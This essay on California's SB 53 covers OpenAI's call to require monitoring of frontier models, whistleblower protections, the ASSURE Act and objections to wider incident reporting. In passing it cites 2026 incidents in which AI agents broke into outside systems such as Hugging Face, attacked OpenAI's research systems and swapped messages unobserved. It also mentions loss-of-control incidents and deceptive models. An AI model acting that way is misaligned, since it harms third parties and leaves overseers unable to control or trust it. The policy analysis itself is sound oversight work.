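On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had not supported until the governor signed it. The company wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined these as conduct that could bypass an outsider's security controls and compromise their confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

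The definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but little else that went wrong in 2026. The Philadelphia tip did not bypass any security controls, and neither did the incomplete visa applications that Claude reportedly submitted to the State Department. The agents' attack on OpenAI's own research systems did not involve an outsider. Still, the request went further than a duty to report after the fact. Most of the delays in these cases arose because nobody was watching the tests, and a reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not fix that.

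Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. He also found OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny". Other critics suspected that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its unreleased models were. OpenAI's motives matter less than whether the change is good. However, the request came ten days before the end of the legislative session, and lawmakers had not changed the definition by December.

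### What employees may disclose

SB 53 bars a developer from using a contract or the threat of retaliation to silence certain employees. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to any employee who uses it. They must share the reports with their directors every quarter, but withhold a report from any director accused in it. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

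Staff at Porton Down had no such protection, but it has gaps that matter in cases like Hugging Face. It covers only employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who saw agents swapping messages in May would have struggled to claim that 50 lives were at risk.

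California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, might help such an engineer because it protects any employee who reports what he reasonably believes is a breach of the law. But it does not protect an employee who tells the victim directly, which in the Hugging Face case would have been the quickest way to stop the harm. SB 53's new protections probably do not cover staff at an outside testing firm such as Irregular, which built some of Anthropic's tests, because the firm is not a frontier developer.

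### The ASSURE Act and outside evaluators

On 7 December Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, introduced the ASSURE Act, which would amend SB 53. It would add loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer to the incidents that developers must report, and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk. The bill would also let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders, including orders to disclose information about an incident.

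The bill would also lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). This change has attracted the most attention, but would not by itself have covered the Hugging Face incident, in which nobody was hurt. It could matter a great deal for deceptive models, because it is much easier to show that a model raises the risk of one death than of more than 50.

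Under a 24-hour deadline, Anthropic would have had to report the three break-ins it found in July by Saturday 25 July, two days before it contacted the first victims. OpenAI would have had to report by 21 July, the day it published its first post. Neither would have found this very hard, since a first report can be short and the developer can amend it later.

The bill's larger change is to require outside scrutiny. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and the state would assign evaluators to work inside the largest companies. A state evaluator with the right powers would not have had to accept the limits that OpenAI set on METR's investigation. In 2025, lawmakers considered a weaker form of scrutiny, independent safety audits, but removed it from SB 53 (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation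 and Enforcement Steps*). San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* attributes the weakening of SB 53 to a committee that decides the fate of bills in secret, and to further changes by 5 September.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, now supports amending it. Governor Gavin Newsom's administration has recommended baseline safety standards and a way to shut models down, both of which were in a bill he vetoed in 2024. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would override state laws on AI model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it.

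### Objections to a broader duty

A detailed report of an agent's attack also shows others how to carry it out. If OpenAI had published the details of the flaw in Artifactory on 6 July, the day it told JFrog, it would have put every other user of the program at risk. This is a strong objection to immediate publication, but a much weaker one to a confidential report. A state office collecting such reports would still become a target for hackers, so the reports should leave out working attack code until the software's maker has fixed the flaw.

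The evidence so far suggests that too few reports are a bigger problem than too many, though a broad duty to report could also overwhelm officials with trivial incidents. Anthropic's search for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million records, nearly all of them harmless. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi (2026) lists sorting incident reports among the choices that California has to make early, and also wants the state to ensure that it hears enough about serious incidents. Ziosi warns that acting too soon could entrench rules that don't work, while waiting could leave people exposed. A rule limited to actions that affect outsiders would leave out most trivial incidents, and a small team could read reports of all eighty incidents at OpenAI.

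Cost is a better argument against compulsory monitoring than against compulsory reporting, because even a small developer can afford to email somebody whose server its agent has damaged. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, says in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the rules OpenAI proposed could protect it from smaller rivals, who would have to pay for extra staff and technology. OpenAI made much the same argument in 2025, when it was lobbying for fewer state rules. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary. SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, and lawmakers could do the same with monitoring.

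I expect companies to take most seriously the objection that reporting makes them less candid, and California has just given them a reason to be. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents, and the figure appeared in a lawsuit against it within seven weeks of the subpoena. A company that keeps poor records, or never searches them, has nothing to hand over. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by barring the state from using a prompt report as evidence against the company that filed it, while still letting the state sue over the underlying harm. They would also have to penalize companies that don't search their records, because otherwise not reading the logs would still be the safest legal strategy.
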